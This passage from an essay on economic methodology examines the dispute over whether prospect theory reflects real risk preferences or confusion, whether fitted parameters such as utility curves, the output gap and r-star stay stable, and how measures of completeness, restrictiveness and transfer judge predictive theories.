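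Bernheim and colleagues also used their data to test Oprea's two replies. If the first is right and quiz errors merely identify people who take shortcuts everywhere, subjects without errors should show weaker patterns in the risky tasks too, but their patterns were slightly stronger. If the second is right and correcting the errors removed the confusion, the errors should not have predicted who would later mistake a riskless task for a risky one, but they did. In Oprea's data, people with more quiz errors showed stronger patterns in both lotteries and mirrors, so the two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on the first reply.

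People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In one of the experiments, 82% of subjects reported doing calculations for the riskless choices, but only 48% did for the risky ones. This makes it less likely that the same shortcut or arithmetic error explains the choices in both.

These results are strong evidence that confusion produced most of the matching in this kind of experiment. They are less direct evidence about the fourfold pattern, because Bernheim and colleagues used only gains and asked for choices, not valuations. They also did not test loss aversion. People who fully understand a mirror might still misprice it in the way prospect theory would suggest, or turn down mixed boxes that can only pay them money. Even with the reminder, subjects chose the smaller payment in 27% of the riskless tasks, though these choices no longer resembled risk aversion.

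### Two meanings of "preference"

Better experiments can show how many people misprice mirrors they understand, and how much of the noise in Oprea's lotteries also appears in other studies. They can't settle whether prospect theory describes "risk preferences", because the people arguing about it use the phrase in different senses.

Oprea explains in a footnote that he uses "preference" only for the ranking of options that matters to a person's welfare. Economists more often use the word for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, whether or not it is sensible. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that this difference in usage explains much of the attention Oprea's claim received. If "preference" has Oprea's meaning, he is correct that probability weighting doesn't express true risk preferences, but Kahneman and Tversky had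 already said so in 1979. Under the usual meaning, the claim would refute prospect theory if it were true, but it is false, since people who misjudge lotteries still choose between them as the theory describes.

Wakker, who wrote a textbook on prospect theory, accepts for the sake of argument that the mirrors produced the pattern, but denies that this counts against the theory. Kahneman and Tversky did not think the pattern was rational or confined to risk. They took the idea of a reference point from perception, where people notice changes in brightness, loudness or temperature more readily than absolute levels, and they supported the shape of their value curve with riskless examples. A theory built on perception would lead us to expect the same pattern with riskless mirrors. Wakker thinks complexity helps to explain probability weighting but does not replace it.

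Oprea's shorter reply comes close to agreeing. He writes that economists have long read prospect theory as an account of either tastes or shortcuts, and that his evidence supports the second reading without making the patterns any less real.

Wakker's defence limits what we can say the curve describes. If the same curve appears when people value a tenth of $25, its cause is not specific to probability, and "probability weighting" names only a shape. An analyst could keep the equation and still be wrong to say that the woman treats a 10% chance as though it were 16%. She may be hearing "ten out of a hundred" and giving an answer nearer the middle, as she might when guessing a weight or a distance. But evidence from Wu and from Bernheim and colleagues suggests that people who understand a riskless task mostly stop doing this, so the cause may still involve risk.

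Complexity can also enter a theory of choice as a separate term. In *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper from November, the value of a gamble is its expected utility minus a cost that depends on how complicated its probabilities are:

value = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … − cost

Subtracting a cost for the difficulty of evaluating a gamble keeps that difficulty separate from how much a person likes the prizes. But this can't produce the fourfold pattern by itself, at least if value is proportional to money and costs are never negative. A cost of $3.50 would explain why the woman values a 90% chance of $25 at $19 instead of its average payoff of $22.50. But she values a 10% chance of $25 at $4, which is $1.50 above its average payoff, and subtracting a cost can't raise a value. Something else must raise it, such as a taste for long shots, a misperception or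 a careless guess.

### Whether policy should respect the curve

A government that insures people, taxes lotteries or regulates pensions has to decide whether to treat such choices as wishes or as mistakes. The household in the flood insurance example has $100,000 and a 1% chance each year of losing $50,000. According to the 1992 medians, the weight on a 1% chance of a loss is about 0.04, and the household would pay up to $1,280 for full cover. Suppose it buys a policy for $900.

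| What the household really wants | Worth of the cover | Gain or loss at $900 |
|---|---|---|
| What the 1992 curves imply | $1,280 | +$380 |
| Expected utility with risk aversion of 2 | $990 | +$90 |
| The best average outcome | $500 | −$400 |

The purchase is the same in each row. An official who takes the curve as a taste would leave the market alone, and so would one who thinks the curve is a mistake but the household is genuinely averse to risk. An official who thinks the household would, on reflection, care only about averages might cap the premium or warn people against buying. An official who considers the weighting a mistake therefore still has to find out what the household would want without it before making a welfare judgement.

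Oprea concludes that economists should not build patterns like probability weighting into welfare analysis or policy design. Wakker draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise. He argues that because the distortions are irrational, economists need prospect theory to measure them, so that they can subtract them from people's choices and recover something closer to their real tastes. Wakker and two colleagues proposed a method for this in 2001. The method relies on the theory more heavily than forecasting does, because an economist who subtracts the wrong distortion will infer the wrong tastes. The woman's answers, for example, fitted both a weight of 0.16 with a straight curve for money and a weight of 0.20 with a bent one.

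Bernheim and colleagues worry more about economists who see mistakes where there are none, since a government may then overrule choices that people had good reasons to make. They call a choice "improvable" if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. The term covers sensible shortcuts as well as blunders. A shopper who doesn't compare ten insurance policies may be using her time well, but an adviser who compares them once for a thousand clients can still help her.

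They tried two other ways of detecting improvable choices. One was to check whether people could state the chances and payments correctly. People who could were, if anything, more risk averse than those who couldn't, so misreading the options doesn't explain the risk aversion. But this check also missed about a quarter of the plain errors in the riskless tasks, and may miss more in risky ones.

The other was to ask people how confident they were. Those who were less confident chose the safe option less often, which would suggest that people truly prefer caution and take risks by mistake, the reverse of what the mirrors suggest. But when Bernheim and colleagues asked for reasons, the riskiness of the chosen option was a top-rated reason in half of the risky choices that people were less than fully sure about. These people may have doubted the outcome rather than their choice, as someone can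 be certain she was right to buy a lottery ticket but unsure whether it will win.

All these methods assume that there is a true preference to recover. Kahneman and Tversky made the same assumption in 1979, when they wrote that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable" results and that people normally correct them once they notice. Sugden (2024) points out in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that they offered no evidence for this. Sugden and his colleagues later gave people repeated practice at such choices, with real money, and found that the violations often persisted. Oprea cites other experiments in which probability weighting faded with experience, so practice may help with only some tasks.

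In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman defended the more modest idea that people, though inconsistent, can often say which of their conflicting choices better expresses their "true self". Someone who never saves, for example, may feel that she really wants to. Kahneman thought that policy could rely on such judgements without assuming that people are rational underneath. But he also described cases where people can't make them. When people discover that they chose a medical programme when its results were described as lives saved, but rejected the same programme when they were described as lives lost, they are often dumbfounded, and neither choice feels more like their own. Sugden doubts that people have stable views about their true selves as often as Kahneman believed.

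An official could describe the flood risk to the household twice, once as a 1% chance each year and once as a 26% chance over thirty years. If the household would pay $600 a year for cover after the first description and $1,200 after the second, she can show it both answers and ask which one it stands by. If it can't say, she has no true preference to judge the $900 policy against, and correcting the household's choices for probability weighting will not supply one.

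## Whether fitted quantities hold when the task, the data or the policy changes

An analyst can test a fitted parameter by changing something that should not affect it and estimating it again. If the parameter describes something real and lasting, the two estimates should be close. They can also be far apart. For example, if a household would pay twice as much for flood cover when an official describes the same risk differently, its choices give two very different estimates of how much it dislikes risk. Researchers have run such tests on utility curves, attitudes to risk, the state of the economy, option prices and the demand for schooling, with very mixed results.

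### New questions, new curves

The set of questions is the easiest thing to change. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, had 41 students choose between pairs of gambles, such as a 60% chance of £200 or £10 for certain. All the students saw the same five probabilities, the same smallest prize (£10) and the same largest prize (£500). The prizes in between were £20, £50, £100 and £200 for one group, and £310, £410, £460 and £490 for the other.

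Stewart and colleagues fitted expected utility theory to 150 choices from each student, leaving out four students who often picked a plainly worse gamble. They set the utility of £500 at 1 and estimated the utility of every other prize from the choices. The utility curve for the group with small prizes rose steeply and then flattened, which economists read as aversion to risk. The curve for the other group bent the opposite way. The first group valued £200 more highly than the second group valued £310. Students were assigned to groups at random, so a prior difference in tastes is unlikely to explain these results.

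Probability weights moved in the same way in another experiment. One group saw chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 99%, and the other saw 1%, 50%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The fitted weight on a 50% chance was higher in the group that saw mostly small chances.

Stewart and colleagues had predicted these shifts from a theory called decision by sampling, in which people have no fixed utility curve. They judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have in mind:

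value of x = number of other amounts that x beats / number of other amounts in mind

In the first group, £200 is larger than four of the five other prizes, which gives it a value of 0.8. In the second group, £310 is larger than only one of the five, which gives it a value of 0.2. The real difference should be smaller, because people also remember amounts from outside the laboratory.

If decision by sampling is right, asking more questions about a range of prizes or probabilities makes the curve steeper in that range. Earlier researchers usually asked about many small prizes and many probabilities near 0 and 1, because they expected the curves to be steepest there, so they may have helped to create the curves they reported.

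Seven economists and psychologists, including Stewart, then checked the finding together, although some had much more at stake in it than others. *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019) combined the five original experiments on gambles with 14 new ones, for a total of 1,880 people. Seven of the eight close replications gave the same result as the originals.

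In four experiments, everyone saw both sets of gambles shuffled together. Participants couldn't tell which set a gamble belonged to, so they had a single collection of amounts in mind, and decision by sampling implies a single curve. Surprisingly, when the researchers later fitted a separate curve to each set, the curves still differed. Two other experiments labelled the sets. In one, videos showed a young British woman presenting one set and an older North American man with a large beard presenting the other.

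| Design | Experiments | Does decision by sampling predict a difference? | Average difference in fitted value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group sees one set | 13 | Yes | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Everyone sees both sets, labelled | 2 | Yes, if people keep them apart | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Everyone sees both sets, unlabelled | 4 | No | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

The differences are on a scale where the largest prize or probability has a value of about 1. A difference of 0.13 where the theory predicts none suggests that something else produces much of the effect.

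Alempaki and colleagues also compared choices directly, without fitting a curve. Some pairs of gambles, such as a 20% chance of £500 against an 80% chance of £100, appeared in both sets. Decision by sampling predicts that people will take the safer gamble more often when most of the other prizes are small, because £100 then ranks higher. Although the fitted curves had moved as predicted, the odds of taking the safer gamble across 20 such pairs were about 10% lower when most of the other prizes were small.

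The fitting itself could explain this. Suppose a man values money in proportion to its amount, and we repeatedly offer him £100 for certain or a 40% chance of £500. The gamble is worth £200 to him, so he should take it. But he makes more mistakes when the prizes are far apart, and takes it only six times in ten. An analyst who assumes that he is equally careful in all his choices will think he is nearly indifferent, and will conclude that £100 is worth almost 40% as much to him as £500. The true figure is 20%. The analyst's fitted curve therefore bends when it should be straight, and it would bend less if fewer of the questions had prizes so far apart.

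Alempaki and colleagues tested this idea on 200 simulated choosers who all had the same fixed utility curve. When errors were equally large in every choice, the usual method recovered the curve well from either set of gambles. When errors grew with the spread of the prizes, the method produced a different curve from each set, much like those from the real experiments. Adding a simple habit of playing safe when the stakes are high had a similar effect.

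This makes the experiments weaker evidence against stable preferences, because a person with a stable curve could have produced the same results. The simulations show that the fitted curve can depend on the questions even when the person's tastes don't, though they don't show that real people have stable curves. If two sets of questions yield different curves for a person whose tastes haven't changed, at least one of those curves is not the person's own. Alempaki and colleagues point out that the right model would in principle remove the problem but may be hard to find.

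### When tasks and questionnaires disagree

Researchers also measure people's willingness to take risks in different ways. Economists usually offer them gambles for real money. Psychologists often ask whether they like taking risks, and medical researchers ask how much they smoke or drink. In a study in Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing all three kinds of measure.

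*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six of the tasks. In one, people pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning a little with each pump and losing it all if the balloon burst. In another, they turned over cards that earned them money until they chose to stop or turned over a loss. The other four offered choices between gambles. In the card game, 79% of people were classified as risk seekers, while nobody was in the balloon task. Only 13% of people got the same classification from all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers randomly shuffled each task's results.

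People's order from least to most willing to take risks also differed between tasks, with rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.34. Fitting prospect theory didn't make the results more consistent. A person's parameters in one task barely predicted her parameters in another. The median weight on losses was 1.36 and 1.64 in two of the gambling tasks but 0.43 in the card game, which would mean that the typical person there minded losing a dollar less than half as much as she enjoyed winning one.

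Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, analysed 39 measures from the same study. They retested 109 of the participants after six months.

| Type of measure | Average correlation with others of its type | Average correlation with itself six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Reported habits, such as smoking | 0.18 | 0.65 |
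| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Noise alone can't explain why the tasks correlate so weakly. If two tasks measured the same lasting trait, and each correlated 0.46 with itself after six months, we would expect them to correlate about 0.46 with each other, but the average correlation between tasks was 0.08.

The questionnaires and reported habits, however, shared a general factor, which Frey and colleagues call R by analogy with g. People's scores on R correlated 0.85 with their scores six months later. The statistical model explained only 31% of the total variance, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R accounted for almost none of the differences between people in the tasks.

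These results count against economists who fit a risk-aversion parameter to a person's choices between a few gambles and then treat it as a trait of that person. They also count against critics who think that people have no lasting attitudes to risk, because R would not be so stable if people made up their attitudes each time they were asked. A realist can therefore reject the fitted parameter as a measure of the trait and still believe that the trait exists.

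The realist still has to show what R measures. Several overlapping causes could produce it, as they could g, and people might also repeat the same flattering picture of themselves every six months. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence on a related trait, impulsivity, where people's descriptions of themselves correlate about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them, while laboratory tasks correlate only about 0.1 with those descriptions. This suggests that questionnaires measure more than self-flattery, although friends may believe what a person says about herself. Hospital visits or accident records would be a better check.

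*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirms the gap in a much larger dataset of 358 measures from 579,114 people. It estimates reliability (the share of the differences between people that isn't random error) at 0.61 for questions about attitudes and 0.25 for tasks. If both types measured the same thing, they would correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. The correlations between different types were about 0.1 or lower.

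Tasks correlated better with one another in these data, at 0.20 on average, perhaps because most concerned investment, insurance or gambling. The reliability of reported habits varied widely. It was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for unethical behaviour, so the category is too broad to trust as a whole. The high figure for smoking may reflect addiction as much as a taste for risk.

The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Tasks that measured risk-taking showed no such link on average, but the results differed greatly from task to task. A researcher who used only one task could therefore have reported that these people take more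 risks, or fewer, depending on the task.

R also can't replace the parameter it outperforms. An insurer could use R to rank people, but not to predict whether someone will pay $700 or $900 for flood cover.

### Gaps that change with hindsight

People may answer differently because the questions have changed, but last year's output should stay the same whatever happens next year. The output gap, which Lucas used in his Phillips curve, doesn't have this stability, because statisticians can measure output but have to estimate its trend. On a logarithmic scale,

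output = trend + gap

The economist knows roughly what is on the left, but neither number on the right. She has to assume something about how trends behave, for example that they follow a straight line.

Suppose output in five successive years is 100, 103, 106, 109 and 110. A straight line through these points rises by 2.6 a year and reaches 110.8 in the fifth year, so output seems to be 0.8 below trend. In the next two years output is 111 and 112. The economist fits the line again:

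| Data available | Trend growth per year | Trend in year 5 | Gap in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 110.8 | −0.8 |
| Years 1 to 7 | 2.0 | 109.3 | +0.7 |

Year 5 now looks like a boom instead of a slump, even though nobody has corrected the figure for that year. A central bank that cut interest rates in year 5 to help a weak economy would learn two years later that, by the same method, the economy had been overheating.

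Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, applied eight methods of estimating the output gap to American data. For each quarter from 1965 to 1997, they compared an estimate based on the figures available at the time with one based on the data available in early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. Correlations between the early and late estimates ranged from 0.49 for the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a popular way of drawing a smooth trend, to 0.89 for two other methods.

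They then repeated the exercise using the corrected data up to each quarter, as if the statisticians had published the correct figures from the start. Most of the revisions to the estimated gap remained. The main problem, as in the example, was that the latest part of a trend can't be estimated well until later data arrive. Methods that also used inflation data did no better. The errors were persistent, so a central bank that misjudged the gap in one quarter would probably misjudge it in the same direction in the next.

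Official estimates had similar faults. For the 1980s and early 1990s, the typical revision to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates of the gap was 2.84 percentage points, while the gap typically varied by 2.44. These figures may understate the errors, because the later estimates could also be wrong. The estimates from the eight methods mostly rose and fell together, so economists could be more confident that the economy was weakening than that it was below its trend.

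A realist about the output gap might look for support in inflation, which should rise when output is above its trend. Orphanides and van Norden report in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* that many gaps estimated with hindsight seem quite useful for predicting inflation. The same measures did much worse when the forecaster could use only the estimates available at the time. The success with hindsight is some evidence that the gap corresponds to something in the economy, but it is weaker than it looks because some methods use inflation to estimate the gap. Hindsight estimates from those methods already contain information about the inflation they are meant to predict.

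### An interest rate nobody can observe

Central banks also rely on the natural rate of interest, or r-star, the inflation-adjusted short-term interest rate consistent with an economy producing at its potential. Liberty Street Economics' *A Window into Bond Investors' Uncertainty About R‑Star* (2026) describes it as a guide for monetary policy. Policy stimulates the economy when the actual rate is below r-star and holds it back when the rate is above.

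In a 1967 speech quoted in the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates*, Milton Friedman said that a central bank "cannot know what the 'natural' rate is" and that the rate would change over time. Economists now infer it with models. The best-known model, by Thomas Laubach and John Williams, uses output, inflation and the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Its builders adapted it after the pandemic. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* publishes both the estimates made at the time and the current ones, so readers can see how much they have changed.

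Different methods of estimating the natural rate of interest agreed on its general direction for a long time. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* compares model estimates with market participants' views and finds that all of them fell before the pandemic but then diverged substantially. Kaykhusraw and Siklos (2026) also find long periods in which the rate implied by market forecasts differed from central banks' benchmarks. As with the output gap, the estimates seem more reliable for the broad movement than for the level at any one time.

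Policy-makers need to know the level of the natural rate. Suppose the actual rate after inflation is 1% and the best estimate of the natural rate is 1.6%, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 2.8%. On the best estimate, the actual rate is 0.6 points below the natural rate, so policy is stimulating the economy. At the top of the range it is 1.8 points below, and the stimulus is stronger. At the bottom it is 0.6 points above, and policy is holding the economy back.

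Some economists have responded by changing the quantity they estimate. *Monetary Policy and the Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2025) argues that existing model estimates are often too imprecise and volatile for practical use, and proposes a measure that smooths out short-term movements. It considers a horizon of about five years a reasonable balance. In August the San Francisco Fed (2026) published estimates of this measure. They put the Federal Reserve's policy rate half to three-quarters of a point below neutral, as 93.5 The Lloyd (2026) reported, but with high uncertainty.

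It is more useful to ask whether a central bank would do better by following the five-year rate than to ask, as a Platonist would, whether that rate is closer to the true natural rate. The first question is about adequacy for a purpose. The San Francisco Fed argues that the five-year rate would have signalled the need for lower rates in the pandemic before inflation and unemployment moved. But the published estimates use data up to the end of 2025. A fair test would use only what the Federal Reserve knew in early 2020, just as Orphanides and van Norden tested output gap estimates using only the data available at the time.

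### A formula that traders used

The people or markets under study sometimes react to the model, though the checks so far have assumed they don't. Michelson's *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) calls a measurement reflexive if it can change either the thing it measures or the process that produces the data. If a sociologist flies people to New York to ask what they think of the city, the trip may change their opinion. If US immigration enforcement phones people to ask whether they are in the country illegally, the number of illegal immigrants stays the same but the answers become useless. Michelson argues that researchers can't fix such problems just by subtracting a constant error, and that they need a model of how the measurement affects people.

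A pricing formula can affect a market in a similar way. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a future date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such a right should cost. It depends on the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves in a year. In the simple case where the fixed price equals today's share price and interest is zero, the formula becomes

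option price = S × (2 × N(σ√T / 2) − 1)

S is the share price, σ the volatility and T the time in years. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A one-year option on a $100 share with a volatility of 20% should cost $7.97.

Suppose the option trades at $10. A trader who trusts the formula will sell it and hold some of the shares as protection, expecting to gain about $2. If enough traders do this, the price will fall towards $8. An economist who then compares prices with the formula will find a close match, partly because traders believed the formula.

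Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argue that traders' use of the Black–Scholes formula helped bring option prices in Chicago into line with it. When an options exchange opened there in 1973, its early prices often differed considerably from the formula's. The fit improved as traders used the theory to look for mispriced options, and as changes in the market, such as cheaper trading, made the theory's assumptions more accurate. MacKenzie and Millo conclude that the theory did not succeed by discovering a pattern of prices that was already there.

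The fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987, after which options that protect their owners against a large fall became more expensive than the formula implied. Traders can see this by running the formula backwards to find the volatility that would justify a price. In the example, a price of $10 implies a volatility of about 25%. According to the model, all options on the same shares with the same end date should imply the same volatility. Since the crash, options that pay out in a slump have usually implied a higher volatility than the others. The shares can't have two volatilities over the same period, so at least one of these numbers isn't the shares' volatility. Traders still use the numbers as a convenient way to quote prices.

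A realist can accept much of this history. Buying underpriced options and selling overpriced ones is a real mechanism, and it worked better when trading costs were low. But the formula's close fit in the early 1980s was poor evidence that it would hold in a market where people feared another crash. To separate a formula's accuracy from its influence, an economist would have to compare prices in markets where traders use the formula with prices in markets where they don't.

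### Forecasting a policy before it starts

Economists can test whether a model's parameters are structural in Lucas's sense by fitting the model before a new policy begins and checking its forecast afterwards. Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in the late 1990s, allowed an unusually good test. It paid poor mothers if their children went to school, and it started in randomly chosen villages, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing these villages with the others.

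Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, fitted a model of how parents decide about children and schooling. They used no data from families who had received the subsidy, but they could still estimate its effect because the wages that children in these villages could earn varied.

A simplified case shows why that helps. Suppose a family has 2,000 pesos a month from the parents' work, and its son could earn 600. The government offers 200 if he goes to school. Compare this family with one that has no subsidy but earns 200 more, and whose son could earn 200 less:

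| Family | Income if the son goes to school | Income if he works |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised: parents earn 2,000, son could earn 600 | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| Unsubsidised: parents earn 2,200, son could earn 400 | 2,200 | 2,600 |

The two families face the same choice. If they are alike in other ways and treat a peso from the government like any other peso, they should make the same decision. An economist can then predict what the first family will do by watching the second.

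Todd and Wolpin's forecasts broadly matched the effects that the experiment found, so the model's parameters for how parents weigh school against wages held up when the policy changed. This was a severe test because the subsidy could have worked quite differently. Parents might have distrusted the government, or taken the payment as a sign that school was worth more than they had thought.

The two economists also used the model to design a better subsidy. They calculated that paying less for younger children, most of whom went to school anyway, and more for older ones would raise schooling further at about the same cost. The original experiment gives some reason to believe this, but it did not test the new schedule. The forecast would depend much more on the equations if the payments for older children far exceeded any wage difference used to fit the model.

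When Boston planned to change which schools families could apply to, the economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast the effects before the new system began, using models of how parents trade off distance against other features of a school. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2021) compares their forecasts with what happened. For one of the two grades they studied, a simple rule of thumb did as well as the more elaborate models.

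Much of the error in Pathak and Shi's forecasts came from wrong predictions of who would apply, and less from the estimates of parents' tastes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of families in a district will put the nearest school first. If the city expects 500 applicants, the forecast is 300 families. If only 400 apply, the true number is 240, and the forecast is 60 too high. When Pathak and Shi used the characteristics of the actual applicants, their models predicted better than the rule of thumb.

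This correction is legitimate for testing whether the estimated tastes were stable. It would not have helped the officials, who had to decide how many classrooms to open before anyone had applied. A model can therefore forecast the effects of a reform poorly even when one of its parameters stays the same after the reform.

### Which quantities lasted

The parameters that lasted best describe how people respond to a trade-off they already face. Mexican parents had been weighing school against wages, and Boston parents distance against quality, long before the policies changed, so the data contained many examples of the trade-offs that the reforms would alter. Broad comparisons also held up fairly well. Questionnaires ranked people by their attitude to risk in much the same order six months later, and different methods usually showed the output gap moving in the same direction.

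Exact levels and shapes held up less well. A utility curve fitted to one set of gambles, a person's weight on losses in one card game and this quarter's output gap all depend heavily on an assumption that the data can hardly test, such as how people make mistakes or where a trend is heading. When the questions change or new figures arrive, the same assumption gives a different estimate.

The tests that parameters passed also support only part of each model. Todd and Wolpin's model assumes that parents look years ahead and weigh every possible future. The experiment supports the claim that parents respond to the cost of school roughly as the model implies, but parents who only asked their neighbours whether school was worth a lost wage might have responded in much the same way.

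## Whether accurate prediction is enough

A government that only wants to know how many more children will go to school can use Todd and Wolpin's forecast whether parents decide by planning years ahead or by asking their neighbours. Friedman judged theories by such forecasts. But accuracy is hard to judge, because an error that seems large may be the smallest anyone could achieve, an equation flexible enough to fit any behaviour will also fit the behaviour observed, and a model that predicts one group of people may fail with another. Economists now have a measure for each problem.

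### How much of the predictable part a model captures

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, describes an experiment in Zurich in which 179 students valued a 95% chance of winning 20 Swiss francs. The average winnings are 19 francs, but the students' average answer was 15.16 francs, with a standard deviation of 4.26. A theory that uses only the prize and the chance has to predict the same answer for every student. Its best prediction is therefore 15.16, with an average squared error of 4.26², or about 18. To reduce this error, an economist would need information about the individual students.

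Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this limit as a benchmark. They define a model's completeness as the share of the possible improvement over a crude baseline that it achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

They applied it to the Zurich students' 8,906 valuations of 50 gambles, half with gains and half with losses. Under their baseline, people value every gamble at its average payoff. The best achievable error comes from a table of the students' average answer to each gamble. They scored the models and the table by cross-validation, holding back a tenth of the data each time.

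| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table of average answers | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory the calculation is

(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 0.95

An error of 67.38 means that the theory typically misses by about 8 francs, but the table does only slightly better. By contrast, when Fudenberg and colleagues tested theories of how people make up random coin tosses, the best was only 24% complete, so psychologists probably still have regularities to find there.

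The table of average answers is the most accurate rule here, but it explains nothing and gives no prediction for a 51st gamble. Ranking theories by completeness alone would still place it above prospect theory.

Completeness also depends on the baseline. On the 25 gambles with gains, Einsiedler reports errors of 98.19 for the average payoff, 89.31 for expected utility and 61.70 for the table. With the average payoff as the baseline, expected utility is 24% complete. Einsiedler prefers a cruder baseline, the midpoint between the two prizes, which has an error of 133.69. Using the midpoint raises the completeness of expected utility to 62%, but raises that of prospect theory only from 95% to 97%.

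### Credit for ruling things out

Prospect theory's 95% would be less impressive if the theory could have matched almost any answers. To find out, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, made up sets of answers to the 25 gambles with gains. The answers were random except that each had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a plainly better gamble had to get a higher value. They then fitted the theory to each set:

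restrictiveness = theory's average error on made-up data / baseline's average error on made-up data

A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. Prospect theory, with three parameters, scored 0.28, so it removed 72% of the baseline's error on behaviour that nobody has ever shown, compared with 95% on the real students. Its success with the students is still evidence that it captures something about them, but much weaker evidence than the 95% suggests.

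A rival theory, disappointment aversion, holds that people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent. Its restrictiveness was 0.47, so it rules out more, but it was only 27% complete on the real data. Expected utility is stricter still, and much of what it rules out is what the students did. In an earlier version of the paper, which defined restrictiveness slightly differently, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) put expected utility's restrictiveness at 0.81 and its completeness at 18%.

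Counting parameters is a poor way to judge how flexible a theory is. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games, in which each player tends to choose whatever would do best against an opponent who moves at random. Its one parameter sets the strength of this tendency. The model's restrictiveness was 0.97, yet it was still 73% complete. This is arguably a greater achievement than prospect theory's, because the model could have fitted very few other patterns of play.

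Prospect theory's own parameters differ in the same way. The parameter that bends the weighting curve greatly improved the fit to the students' data and made the theory only a little more flexible. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole curve improved the fit only a little and made the theory much more flexible.

Experimenters can also make the test harder. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose to 0.57 for gambles with three possible outcomes and to 0.83 for a set of gambles with six. A close fit to people's valuations of six-outcome gambles would therefore be much better evidence for the theory than an equally close fit to the Zurich data.

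Both measures still allow the economist to choose the parameters after seeing some of the answers. Einsiedler asked how well a theory predicts when its parameters come from earlier research. For prospect theory, the parameters came mainly from an analysis of 166 papers. Einsiedler drew values at random from the range the literature makes plausible and predicted the Zurich valuations without fitting any parameters.

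| Completeness, with the midpoint as baseline | Gains, fitted | Gains, from the literature | Losses, fitted | Losses, from the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 | −0.29 |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | −0.51 |

For gains, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85%. For losses, both did worse than guessing the midpoint. Over gains and losses together, even assuming that people value a gamble at its average payoff worked better than prospect theory with parameters from the literature (0.44 versus 0.17).

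The trouble with losses came mainly from the two largest gambles. Matching the students' answers required an exponent for money of about 1.4, far above most earlier estimates. An economist who had fitted the theory to those answers would not have noticed the problem, because the fitted version was 98% complete.

Einsiedler's measure scores every draw separately, so it penalises a theory for disagreement among earlier studies even if the theory's predictions are good on average. When Einsiedler spread prospect theory's parameters evenly over all the values the theory allows, single draws did worse than the midpoint for gains, but the average of their predictions was 81% complete. An insurer would use something like that average, and so would predict better than it would with a single draw.

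### New people and new gambles

An insurer also has to predict the behaviour of customers it has never studied. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses valuations of gambles from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. It compares expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods that assume nothing about how people choose. One is a random forest, which uses yes-or-no questions about prizes and probabilities to sort gambles into many small groups, predicts one value for each group, and averages the predictions from many different sortings.

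When trained and tested on the same group of people, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times as large as the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times as large.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted to the new group itself. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so both could predict very well, but the random forest could do much worse.

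Andrews and colleagues found that the forest did badly because the gambles changed, not because it had learned the quirks of one group of people. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people had valued almost exactly the same gambles, and all the methods transferred about equally well among those groups.

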